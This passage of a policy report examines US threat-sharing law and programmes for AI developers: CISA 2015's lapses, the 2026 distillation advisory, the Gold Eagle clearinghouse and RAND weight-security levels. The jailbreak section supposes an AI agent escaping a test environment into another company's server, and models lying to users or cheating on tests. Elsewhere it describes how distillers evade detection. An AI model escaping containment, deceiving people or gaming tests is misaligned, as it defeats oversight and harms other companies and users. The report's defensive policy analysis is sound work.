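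A company that shares an indicator electronically with the federal government normally has to use the system run by the Department of Homeland Security to be protected from lawsuits. If it emails the NSA instead, it may lose that protection, though it keeps others, such as the exemption from freedom of information requests. The Act lets the president add a second entry point at another agency, but not at the Defense Department or the NSA. A cautious developer can send the indicator to Homeland Security first and then discuss it with the NSA, because the Act covers follow-up conversations about an indicator that the company has already shared.

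The Act's practical effect is hard to measure. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits it with enabling a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers who got into American telephone networks. Companies and the FBI worked together, and the information they gathered went to 80 other countries. The example is plausible, but phone companies facing such a serious intrusion might have called the FBI even without the Act.

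### Repeated extensions and lapses

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life, and since 2025 it has kept it going with short extensions:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | The Act lapsed when the government shut down |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress restored it until 30 January 2026 |
| 31 January 2026 | It lapsed again |
| 3 February 2026 | A spending law restored it until 30 September |
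| September 2026 | A stopgap funding law extended it to 11 December |

The Act was therefore in force on 5 December 2026 but due to expire in six days. Section 1706 of the House's defence bill would extend it through 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations asked congressional leaders in November to keep the provision. But in July, a Senate vote to begin debating its own version of the bill failed 50 to 46, because it needed 60 votes. If the defence bill doesn't pass by 11 December, the Act will need another stopgap extension to avoid a third lapse.

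The Act has faced repeated delays despite wide support. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, has blocked a longer renewal because he wants it to address free speech concerns. Industry groups argue that a lapse would also endanger Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for software flaws.

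The earlier lapses seem to have done little damage. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* judged that the first one had limited effect on sharing. But companies had good reason to expect Congress to restore the Act, and the February law made the renewal retroactive, so the limited effect doesn't show that the Act is unnecessary. A lapse with no expected end could do more damage. An agency can prepare for one by writing confidentiality terms into its agreements with developers, although those terms can't stop a third party from suing.

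### Jailbreaks, distillation and misbehaving models

Congress wrote the Act with computer networks in mind, and its text doesn't mention jailbreaks or distillation. Whether it covers them depends largely on its definition of a "cybersecurity threat". The Act defines this as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or the information on it. The definition excludes an action that "solely involves" breaking a consumer's terms of service.

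Some jailbreaks fit this definition well. If a prompt makes an AI agent reveal a customer's files or run an attacker's commands, it defeats a security control, and the Act should protect a developer that shares it. It is less certain that the Act covers a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent. The filter it defeats protects the public, and the developer's computers and data may be as secure as before. A lawyer could argue that any safeguard is a security control, but a careful company might not want to test that argument in court.

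It is even harder to tell whether the Act protects warnings about distillation. A company that buys an ordinary subscription and trains a model on the answers may have only broken the terms of service, which the exclusion covers. Protection is more likely if the company used false identities, got around a block on its country or extracted hidden reasoning that the developer doesn't show to users, because those actions look more like unauthorised access and a loss of confidentiality. The exclusion also mentions only consumer terms, so it may not apply to the many distillers that use business accounts. The Act probably protects a warning about a large covert campaign, but the developer should describe the false accounts and evasion in the warning, as well as the volume of questions.

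The Act's definition of a threat indicator doesn't require a human attacker, so it could cover some misbehaviour by a model itself. If an agent breaks out of a test environment and gets into another company's server, the technical details would probably count as threat indicators. The Act probably doesn't cover a model that lies to its users or cheats on a test without breaching any system, although other developers would want to know about that behaviour too.

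Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. He also asked when the public might see information that companies voluntarily give the government. The House bill would add a definition of AI to the Act, but this alone won't settle whether a jailbreak is a threat indicator. Homeland Security and the Justice Department could help sooner by publishing worked examples.

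### The distillation warning of September 2026

The September advisory on Chinese distillation, the most prominent recent warning about attacks on AI developers, shows how the steps work in practice.

AI companies were the first to collect much of this information. OpenAI and Google described distillation attempts on 12 February 2026, and Anthropic did so on 23 February. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Anthropic's description was the most detailed. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which a frequent human user could easily reach, so a developer that looked at each account separately would probably have missed many of them.

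In an April memorandum, the White House promised to share intelligence about distillation with American companies, according to New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026). By then, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also using the Frontier Model Forum to exchange information about who was distilling their models, according to Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies*. OpenAI confirmed that it took part.

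On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies and lists the models each allegedly copied. It also describes "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that hide where a request comes from. If one route is blocked, the distillers' software automatically switches to another. According to the agencies, MiniMax also tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

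Because the agencies removed their sources, they give almost no evidence for their boldest claims. They assess that the Chinese government "likely" knew about the campaigns, but don't explain why. Some of the dates are also puzzling. The agencies say DeepSeek gathered data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it used includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and late September 2025, well after the first versions of R1 and V3. DeepSeek's later versions of R1 and V3 could explain part of the mismatch, but Sonnet 4.5 still falls outside the stated period. The mismatch is a reason not to rely on every detail, but it doesn't undermine the main accusation, which the developers had made independently.

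The agencies marked the advisory TLP:CLEAR, so it could reach cloud companies, resellers, and both small and large developers. The disadvantage is that the accused companies can read it too. Few water utilities can do much about distillation, but WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) passed the advisory on to them two days later.

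Some of the warning signs are easy to hide once a distiller knows about them. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs such as accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. A distiller can program its accounts to pause at night, but making them behave differently from each other would be more expensive because it would lose some of the efficiency of running them together.

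The recommended responses are to give suspected distillers subtly different answers, reveal less of the model's reasoning, or quietly switch them to a weaker model. This makes the stolen data less valuable without alerting the distiller. However, a start-up that runs automated jobs all night could look much like a distiller, and would then pay for worse answers without knowing why. Distillers are presumably rare among millions of customers, so false alarms could outnumber real cases, as they do with the nuclear filter. A developer should save secret changes for accounts that show several signs of distillation at once, and have a person review those accounts before making the changes.

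The agencies also recommended that model providers, cloud platforms and resellers compare the activity they see, because the distillers spread their requests across all of them. The Forum does part of this, and three of its members are also large cloud providers. But its members don't include the independent resellers or Elon Musk's xAI, whose model Grok was among the alleged targets. A distiller could exploit these gaps by sending more traffic through companies that don't share what they see.

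China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations as baseless on 9 September. It described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American companies on Chinese models. It also accused Washington of using security agencies to protect private commercial interests, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) includes a translation of the statement. Four of the accused companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, did not immediately respond to questions, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

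The ministry has a point about double standards. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that writers and artists are suing American developers, saying the companies trained on their work illegally. But the fact that distillation is common doesn't excuse false accounts or intermediaries that get around a ban. For a public programme, developers' financial losses from distillation are a weaker reason to help than the security risk, which is that a copied model can have dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

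There is no public record of the last step, in which developers tell the agencies whether the warning signs helped them find new accounts. Developers may have done this privately. Without this feedback, the agencies can't know which signs to keep in the next warning.

### Whether warnings arrive late or say too little

Companies have long complained that the government warns them about things they already know. The distillation case partly supports this complaint, because the public advisory came almost seven months after the developers' own reports. By then, Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which the agencies say it trained partly on data from Anthropic's Fable 5, and Michael Kratsios had publicly accused the company in June of copying Fable 5.

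Officials had promised in April to share intelligence with companies, and they may have briefed the large developers privately long before the public advisory in September. A public advisory can also serve other purposes, such as pressuring Beijing before talks between Trump and Xi Jinping. For a small developer that gets no private briefings, however, the September advisory was probably the first official warning with enough detail to act on.

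The complaint that warnings leave out too much is stronger. A developer can't judge how seriously to take a phrase like "likely with Chinese government awareness" without seeing the evidence for it. Agencies often can't publish that evidence, but they could share it with cleared employees at the affected companies. They could also state how confident they are and whether a claim comes from their own intelligence or from another company's report. Otherwise, two developers might each hear the other's suspicion from the government and treat it as independent confirmation of their own.

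Attackers can abandon a server within days, so its address may be worthless after a month of review. A description of the attackers' methods stays useful for much longer, because methods take effort to change. An agency could therefore get advance approval to release simple technical details such as server addresses almost automatically, and save the slow review for longer reports. The agency should also record when it learned of each threat and when the developer heard about it.

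Meserole rightly argued that channels should put the quality of warnings ahead of their quantity, because important warnings can get lost among minor ones. But an agency can't tell which warnings are useful unless developers tell it which ones they used.

Some of the failings are in how the government is organised. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argued in February that Homeland Security should repair its side of the relationship with industry by launching ANCHOR and explaining what legal protections it offers. CISA has since launched ANCHOR. But in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reports that experts warned CISA's absence from the task force could make it harder for the group to work with infrastructure operators. That is a problem for threat sharing, because Homeland Security runs the entry point that gives companies full legal protection.

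### Voluntary sharing and compulsory reports

All the channels above are voluntary, and critics doubt that companies will share anything embarrassing. The distillation case shows that developers share information readily when they are the victims and want the government's help. It offers little evidence about whether they would report a theft caused by their own carelessness, or a model that had misled the company's engineers. A company that reported such an incident would alone risk lawsuits and bad publicity, while its rivals would get most of the benefit of the warning.

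In a May paper, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes sharing from reporting. Sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and depends on trust. Reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a specific event, usually because the law requires it. The Forum warns against mixing them, because companies will share less if a frank conversation can trigger a legal duty to report. It also asks for precise definitions and for deadlines that leave time for analysis. The Forum's members would have to file the reports, so they benefit from narrow definitions. But the risk that companies will share less is real, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act deals with a similar one by restricting how regulators can use what companies share.

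States were the first to make reporting compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a general deadline of 72 hours, and a similar Illinois law will take effect at the same time.

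These laws mainly address catastrophic harm and cover theft poorly. In California, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a leading model without killing or injuring anyone, the developer wouldn't have to report it under that rule. The rule also doesn't cover distillation, which doesn't involve access to the weights. California's law covers some misbehaviour by models, such as deceiving the developer to escape its controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state may pass reports on to the federal government but isn't required to. The 15-day reporting deadline can also leave other developers exposed to the same attacker for a long time.

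| | Voluntary channels | California's law | Possible federal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights without injury | If the developer chooses | Not required | Probably covered |
| Large distillation campaign | If the developer chooses | Not required | Unclear |
| Attempts to get around safeguards | If the developer chooses | Rarely required | Under study |
| Deadline | None | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | None proposed yet |
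| Who receives it | Other members or agencies | The state's emergency office | Undecided |

The last column reflects the reporting duty that the Super Intelligence Force reportedly plans to study. Requiring a report of every attempt to get around safeguards would be a mistake, because people constantly try to jailbreak popular chatbots and officials would receive a flood of trivial reports. A sensible duty would cover only successful attacks on an important safeguard in which the method worked repeatedly or gave real help with something dangerous.

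The case for a duty to report is much stronger for stolen weights and serious break-ins. These should be rare, a developer has strong reasons to hide them, and other companies may be facing the same attacker. Requiring a first report within 72 hours, with a fuller one later, would match the rule for defence contractors and address the Forum's objection that an early deadline leaves no time for analysis. Until Congress creates such a duty, a deadline in an agreement binds only the developers that sign it.

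## Handling the software flaws that AI models find

Details of an unrepaired software flaw are more dangerous to share than most threat information, because anyone who reads them learns where to break in. AI models now find these flaws faster than many organisations can repair them. The government's main response is a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which relies on a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

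### Coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure is the usual compromise between publishing a software flaw at once and telling only the software's maker. The finder tells the maker privately, the maker prepares a fix (a patch), and they then publish the flaw so that users know to install the patch. Publishing at once could let attackers use the flaw before a fix exists, and a maker who is told privately but given no deadline may leave it unfixed for years.

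Under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the agency first checks whether a reported flaw exists and whether someone has reported it before. It then works with the software's maker to assess the risk and develop a patch. If necessary, it gives users time to test and install the patch before the details come out. CISA, the maker and whoever found the flaw then aim to publish at the same time. If the maker doesn't respond or won't agree to a reasonable timetable, CISA may publish 45 days after first trying to contact it, even without a patch.

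Forty-five days is a long time now that hackers can use AI to write a working attack within minutes of learning about a flaw. The wait is most dangerous if someone else finds the same flaw, which becomes more likely as more people use similar models to search the same code. But a much shorter deadline would be hard on makers of industrial equipment, whose customers can't install a patch without careful testing.

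A go-between helps most when many products contain the same code. In 2021 a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool, exposed hundreds of millions of devices. According to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, commercial products often include open-source code like this, which anyone may read and reuse, but few companies document where they use it. Someone who found the flaw and told only Log4j's volunteer developers would not have reached most of the companies that had to act.

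### The CERT Coordination Center

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. Administrators struggled to warn each other, partly because many had disconnected from the network to protect their computers. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) to set up an emergency contact point. It became the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has passed reports of software flaws between those who find them and the software's makers ever since.

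The law firm K&L Gates argues in a note on Mondaq that SEI's independence as an FFRDC makes it well suited to handle reports of flaws in other organizations' software. A software maker can tell SEI's CERT/CC about a flaw without giving a competitor information it could use to win customers. CERT/CC also isn't a regulator, so it can't fine the maker for the flaw.

CERT/CC coordinated these cases by email for decades. In 2020 it switched to a web platform, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), where the finder, the affected makers and the coordinators can discuss a case together. According to the law firm Steptoe, finders can stay anonymous or give their contact details and join the discussion. CISA uses VINCE for its own disclosure programme.

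VINCE mostly handles flaws in ordinary software, whether a person or an AI model found them. SEI and outside collaborators built a separate open-source platform, FLARE-AI, for flaws in AI systems themselves. Carnegie Mellon University says anyone can use it to report a flaw, and the platform then routes the report to developers, vendors and government agencies. This routing matters because products from dozens of companies may rely on the same underlying model.

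### How Gold Eagle works

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse, and the administration launched it on 14 July 2026, 12 days late. The Treasury manages it, with support from CISA and the Defense Department. Part of its work is to search for flaws, and a White House official said that closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, would do some of the searching, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The clearinghouse is also supposed to keep participants from duplicating each other's software scans.

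Under the process CISA described in August, an organisation sends Gold Eagle the flaws its AI tools have found. Gold Eagle's software checks whether they look genuine and removes duplicates. Each report that meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure then opens a case in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov. CERT/CC and CISA then work as usual with the maker of the affected software until a fix is ready. CISA tells people with traditional reports to keep using VINCE directly.

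Other accounts describe a different order. In July, Cybersecurity Dive reported that VINCE would take in the reports and Gold Eagle would sort them. An SEI spokesman later told the same outlet that VINCE would take in reports at "AI-scale" and rank them with automated tools. CISA's guidance is the safest for a company to follow, since CISA runs the disclosure programme. Even so, a company should ask where its report will be stored and who can read it, because both may depend on which platform receives it.

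Once a patch exists, the maker distributes it and CISA alerts users. Operators of power stations or railways may also need advice on what to fix first, and on what to do if they can't patch an old control system, such as disconnecting it from outside networks. The government can help because it knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting. In September the Federal Transit Administration urged public transit agencies to look at Gold Eagle, according to APTA Passenger Transport's *Critical Cybersecurity Updates for Transportation Stakeholders* (2026).

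Gold Eagle can't make a private company install anything, so a hospital or a bank can ignore its advice. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes the initiative as mainly a way to coordinate repairs.

### Participants and results to date

The White House (2026) promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before" and said Gold Eagle had already begun receiving reports. As of early December, the government had published no known figures for how many reports Gold Eagle had received, how many were genuine, or how many flaws software makers had fixed as a result.

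The list of participants is not public either. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reported that the White House declined to name the companies at the launch. SC Media expected Anthropic to be one of them. SecurityWeek noted that the White House had not disclosed how Gold Eagle ranks flaws. There are good reasons to keep the flaws secret, but an attacker would learn almost nothing from a monthly count of reports and repairs.

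A private competitor has been more open. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched Lightwell in June with $5 billion and 20,000 engineers. By October it had fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries, the shared code that many business programs use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. Premium customers can report a flaw in the exact version they run, and Red Hat writes and tests a patch for that version. Red Hat has a product to sell, so it chose a flattering number, but outsiders can still use that number to judge the project. It also suggests that repairs are slow, since even a very well-funded project fixed only about 100 flaws a month.

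### How many analysts the work needs

The real volumes are secret, so the figures here are hypothetical. Suppose a clearinghouse receives 10,000 reports a month and 40 per cent are duplicates. If each of the remaining 6,000 takes an analyst two hours, the clearinghouse needs 12,000 hours of work a month, or 75 analysts working 160 hours each.

The sum assumes that software removes the duplicates. If a person had to spend ten minutes recognising each one, the 4,000 duplicates would take another 667 hours, or about four more analysts. Software can save far more by checking the reports that remain:

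| Illustrative case | Reports a person reviews | Time for each | Total hours | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only removes duplicates | 6,000 | 2 hours | 12,000 | 75 |
| It also rejects half of the rest as false | 3,000 | 2 hours | 6,000 | 38 |
| It also reproduces each flaw for the analyst | 3,000 | 30 minutes | 1,500 | 10 |

These savings depend on the software's accuracy. If about 3,000 of the reports are genuine and the software wrongly rejects 2 per cent of them, it discards 60 real flaws a month, some of which could be serious. Analysts could recheck a random tenth of the rejected reports, which would take about 600 hours, or four people. This would recover only a few of the discarded flaws, but it would show how often the software is wrong. Adding those four people would raise the programme's staff from 10 to 14, still far below the original 75.

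A shortage of analysts would soon create a long queue. If each review took two hours, 20 analysts could handle 1,600 of the 6,000 reports in the first month. The remaining 4,400 would take them nearly three more months, even if no new reports arrived. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that CERT/CC didn't have the money for enough analysts to run a programme of this size. SEI's answer is automation. That could be enough if its tools perform as well as those in the table's last row, but SEI has published no figures on their accuracy.

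CERT/CC can at least handle the worst flaws first. It and CISA already use a shared method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, to rank flaws by urgency without numerical scores.

### Whether patching is the real bottleneck

Faster sorting doesn't reduce the makers' work. In the example, they would still receive reports of about 3,000 genuine flaws a month. If each flaw took 20 hours to fix and test, the makers would need 375 engineers, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

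Several experts therefore doubt that Gold Eagle is working on the right problem. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that concern about validating reports was "probably a bit outdated", because organisations had become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. He saw more value in telling people what to do about a flaw. The security company Mandiant said in March that patches arrived on average seven days after exploits.

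The government's approach is to fix the most dangerous flaws first. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization" in August, according to a Wiley note on Mondaq. CISA has told civilian agencies to rank flaws by how easily attackers could use them and how much damage that could cause. White House officials said engineers from industry and government would help write the fixes, but didn't say how many engineers.

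Prioritising is sensible, but users also have to install the patches safely. Security workers called October's wave of newly discovered flaws "Black October", and a series of large outages followed in November. One outage hit an internal NSA communications system while the agency was patching an October flaw. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a Washington Sun report that bank executives and the NSA told Congress that updates against AI-driven attacks were causing outages. A congressional official said that organisations were installing more patches at once than their systems could handle.

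The evidence is weaker for the other outages. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) found that officials had explicitly and publicly tied only the NSA's outage to AI. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Microsoft blamed a network upgrade. Still, one clear case at the NSA is a good reason to worry about a small water utility, which has much less expertise.

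Gold Eagle could help by asking makers to release urgent patches immediately and to combine minor ones into a regular monthly update. Makers would have to keep the delayed patches secret, because attackers can compare a patch with the old code to find the flaw. CISA's process already allows time for users to test patches, but a clearinghouse that judged itself only on speed would tend to cut that time first.

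### Whether one store of flaws is too tempting

Moussouris also warned that a central collection of unrepaired flaws is "a juicy target for adversaries". A thief who broke into it could learn about weaknesses in hundreds of products without attacking each maker separately. CERT/CC has always held some secret details of unrepaired flaws, but AI could make the collection much larger.

Officials said in July that they were building a way to pass details of flaws to the people who need them without leaks, but they haven't explained publicly how it will work. Leaks became a more pressing concern when hackers breached a Treasury system. Bracken (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*, that the breach had led House members to question financial regulators about their defences. No public evidence links the breach to Gold Eagle, and CERT/CC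 runs VINCE at Carnegie Mellon, outside the Treasury, but the Treasury houses the clearinghouse that feeds VINCE.

A clearinghouse can limit the damage from a theft by storing less. It could delete exploit code once the software's maker has reproduced the flaw, and keep only a short description for spotting duplicates. It would then miss a few more duplicates, since two finders may describe the same flaw quite differently, but that tradeoff seems worthwhile for the most dangerous flaws.

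### Whether agencies could keep flaws for attack

Companies also have reason to hesitate because the Treasury formed Gold Eagle in consultation with the NSA, which could use unrepaired flaws in its own hacking. The government has a procedure for such conflicts, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies decide whether to tell the software's maker about a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence or military use.

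CISA says that reports it collects through its disclosure programme don't go through that process. Officials therefore can't use the process to hold back a flaw that a company has reported for repair. This is a strong assurance for an ordinary VINCE case, but it doesn't clearly cover flaws that the government's own AI scans discover, or specify whether NSA staff may read a report while the maker is still working on a patch. The Treasury could close both gaps by publishing a rule that every flaw in Gold Eagle goes to the software's maker and that nobody may use one for an attack in the meantime.

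### Whether the right organisations are in charge

Alex Stamos, the chief security officer at Corridor, a firm that secures AI-written code, saw no need for a government clearinghouse. He said companies were already doing the job well and that the government should restore CISA's staff and partnerships instead. In addition to Lightwell, the Linux Foundation and Chainguard have launched their own projects, Akrites and Athena. Stamos and Lorenc both work for companies in this market, so they have some interest in keeping the government's role small. Moussouris separately criticized the Treasury, saying it had neither the mission nor the relationships to coordinate the handling of flaws.

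CISA replies that Gold Eagle supplements private efforts and that CISA itself helps run the clearinghouse. The Treasury also has useful contacts, because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. Handing everything back to CISA would be difficult for now, because the agency has lost more than 1,000 employees since the start of the administration. The private projects can't fully replace a public one either, because they have no access to intelligence about which flaws foreign hackers are using.

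The critics are more persuasive about scale. Most people who find flaws will keep reporting them directly to the software's makers, so Gold Eagle will see only a fraction of them. It also can't stop outside researchers from scanning the same code. Moussouris thought it more realistic to stop government agencies from duplicating each other's scans, which the Treasury could start on without persuading any companies to join.

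SEI's role is legally complicated because the Defense Department sponsors it but the Treasury leads the programme. K&L Gates says an FFRDC may work for another agency only under limited authorities, and only if private firms can't supply the work. The new private clearinghouses make it harder to show that firms can't sort reports, but it is still easy to show that they can't coordinate repairs among rival companies, which need a go-between that none of them owns. An agency that copies this model should describe the centre's task as coordinating repairs and agree with the centre's sponsor on who pays for the analysts.

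Companies also want to know how the law protects them when they report a flaw that has no fix. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that the government had given little detail about these protections. A White House official said in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. A standard contract with confidentiality terms would give participants some protection if the Act lapses again.

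## Securing developers' model weights, data centres and staff

Repairing software flaws blocks some attacks on a developer's network, but an attacker can also bribe an employee, tamper with a server before delivery or hide a microphone in a meeting room. Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 lets agencies help with these problems at a developer's facilities if the developer agrees. How much help the developer needs depends on which attackers it wants to keep out.

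### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) proposed a common scale of five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop. RAND researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building.

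| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Tightly restricted access to weights, searches for hidden devices, an insider threat programme |
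| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, no personal devices near the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network, supervised access for everyone, extremely reliable suppliers |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it, and the number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to eight at SL5. A developer can't make up for a weakness in one area by spending more on another, because excellent software security is little use against someone who can walk into the data centre.

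Limits on how fast data can leave a developer's network were among the most disputed measures. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so slowing their transfer gives the developer more time to notice a theft. Copying a two-terabyte model would take about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second, but about six months at one megabit per second. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would barely affect legitimate use, while others expected them to harm it severely.

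Both groups could be right about different systems. A few hundred researchers reading a model's answers need little capacity. But a service that sends 200 characters a second to each of a million people needs about 1.6 gigabits per second, and a thief who used all that capacity could take the same model in under three hours. The limits therefore suit unreleased models better than popular public ones.

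RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Some of the necessary hardware did not exist. Developers also know too little about the attackers. Many of the national security experts said that most of the major state operations they knew of had never become public, so a company that plans its defences around published cases will underestimate what a state can do.

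The experts agreed on the lower security levels but not the upper ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The requirements for SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed estimates, and an agency shouldn't promise a developer that meeting them will keep a foreign intelligence service out.

### Which level developers reach

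Developers generally do not publish their security levels, as a speaker noted in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI. A June 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, put the leading companies broadly at SL3. Anthropic made a roughly similar claim in May 2025, when it said its new protections should stop most criminal groups but did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company.

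Even an SL3 rating may be too high. The same commentary describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. Using a model is much less serious than stealing its weights, but SL3 requires suppliers to be about as secure as the developer. An agency that wants to know a developer's actual security level should ask for the results of recent break-in attempts, including those made through contractors.

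### Standards and plans since 2024

RAND's security levels were a starting point for developers' own planning, and several groups have since tried to turn them into detailed requirements. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead researcher on the RAND report, proposed a national programme covering hardware, software, staff, facilities and support for all four. The version published by IFP, a Washington think tank, would involve the NSA, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation. The aim is to give the country the option of using Security Level 5 (SL5), so developers would not have to work under its restrictions until the threat justified them.

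The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project, took up this idea. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people from AI companies, government and industry have taken part. The task force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains 43 requirements that supplement NIST's catalogue of security controls. They concentrate on buildings, hardware and staffing, because a developer that wants SL5 by 2028 or 2029 has to start on these now. The standard is only version 0.1, and it leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without the government.

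Official standards are at an earlier stage. In July 2026, NIST (2026) held a workshop with speakers on a RAND standard for SL3, the task force's SL5 standard and CAISI's framework for data-centre security. Staff from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the University of Florida helped lead the discussions. Such workshops are an easy way for research institutions to contribute, because they can share what they know about running large computers without seeing any developer's secrets.

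RAND's original security levels cover model weights but not know-how, which is harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes five parallel levels for the techniques that improve AI systems. It identifies 44 ways to steal these techniques and notes that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough. Its main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people know a complete technique.

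### The recording device at OpenAI

A criminal case from October 2026 shows why conversations need protection too. Federal prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who worked on OpenAI's product team, of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on 28 September. Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that a team searching for surveillance equipment found the recorder two days later.

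The room had no camera at the time, so OpenAI added one. According to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), the FBI says the camera then filmed Alfozan checking behind the television. Other footage allegedly showed him near the room almost a dozen times in September, although he wasn't authorised to use the room. OpenAI gradually reduced his access while it coordinated with the FBI, and fired him on 9 October, the day of his arrest.

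Prosecutors have charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that the complaint does not allege spying. Prosecutors say he may have wanted to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government or both. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that they also allege he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who encouraged him to join a Saudi AI project. A judge denied him bail on 19 October, deeming him a flight risk. He had not yet entered a plea, and the case had not gone to trial.

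OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. If the allegations are true, even perfect security for the weights would not have kept the recorder out. The search team seems to have made the biggest difference, because it found the device within two days. Government specialists could offer such searches to smaller developers without a search team. The government has its own reason to help, because prosecutors say officials met OpenAI executives in that room around the time someone installed the device.

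### Vetting staff

NSPM-11 mentions help with vetting but doesn't create a new kind of background check. The most thorough existing check is the investigation for a security clearance. A RAND guide for applicants covers subjects that worry them, including foreign contacts, finances, criminal records, drug use and personal relationships. An agency can sponsor a private employee who needs classified information. ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024) cites a 2010 executive order on classified information that covers private companies. But most of a developer's staff never need classified information, and clearances are normally open only to American citizens.

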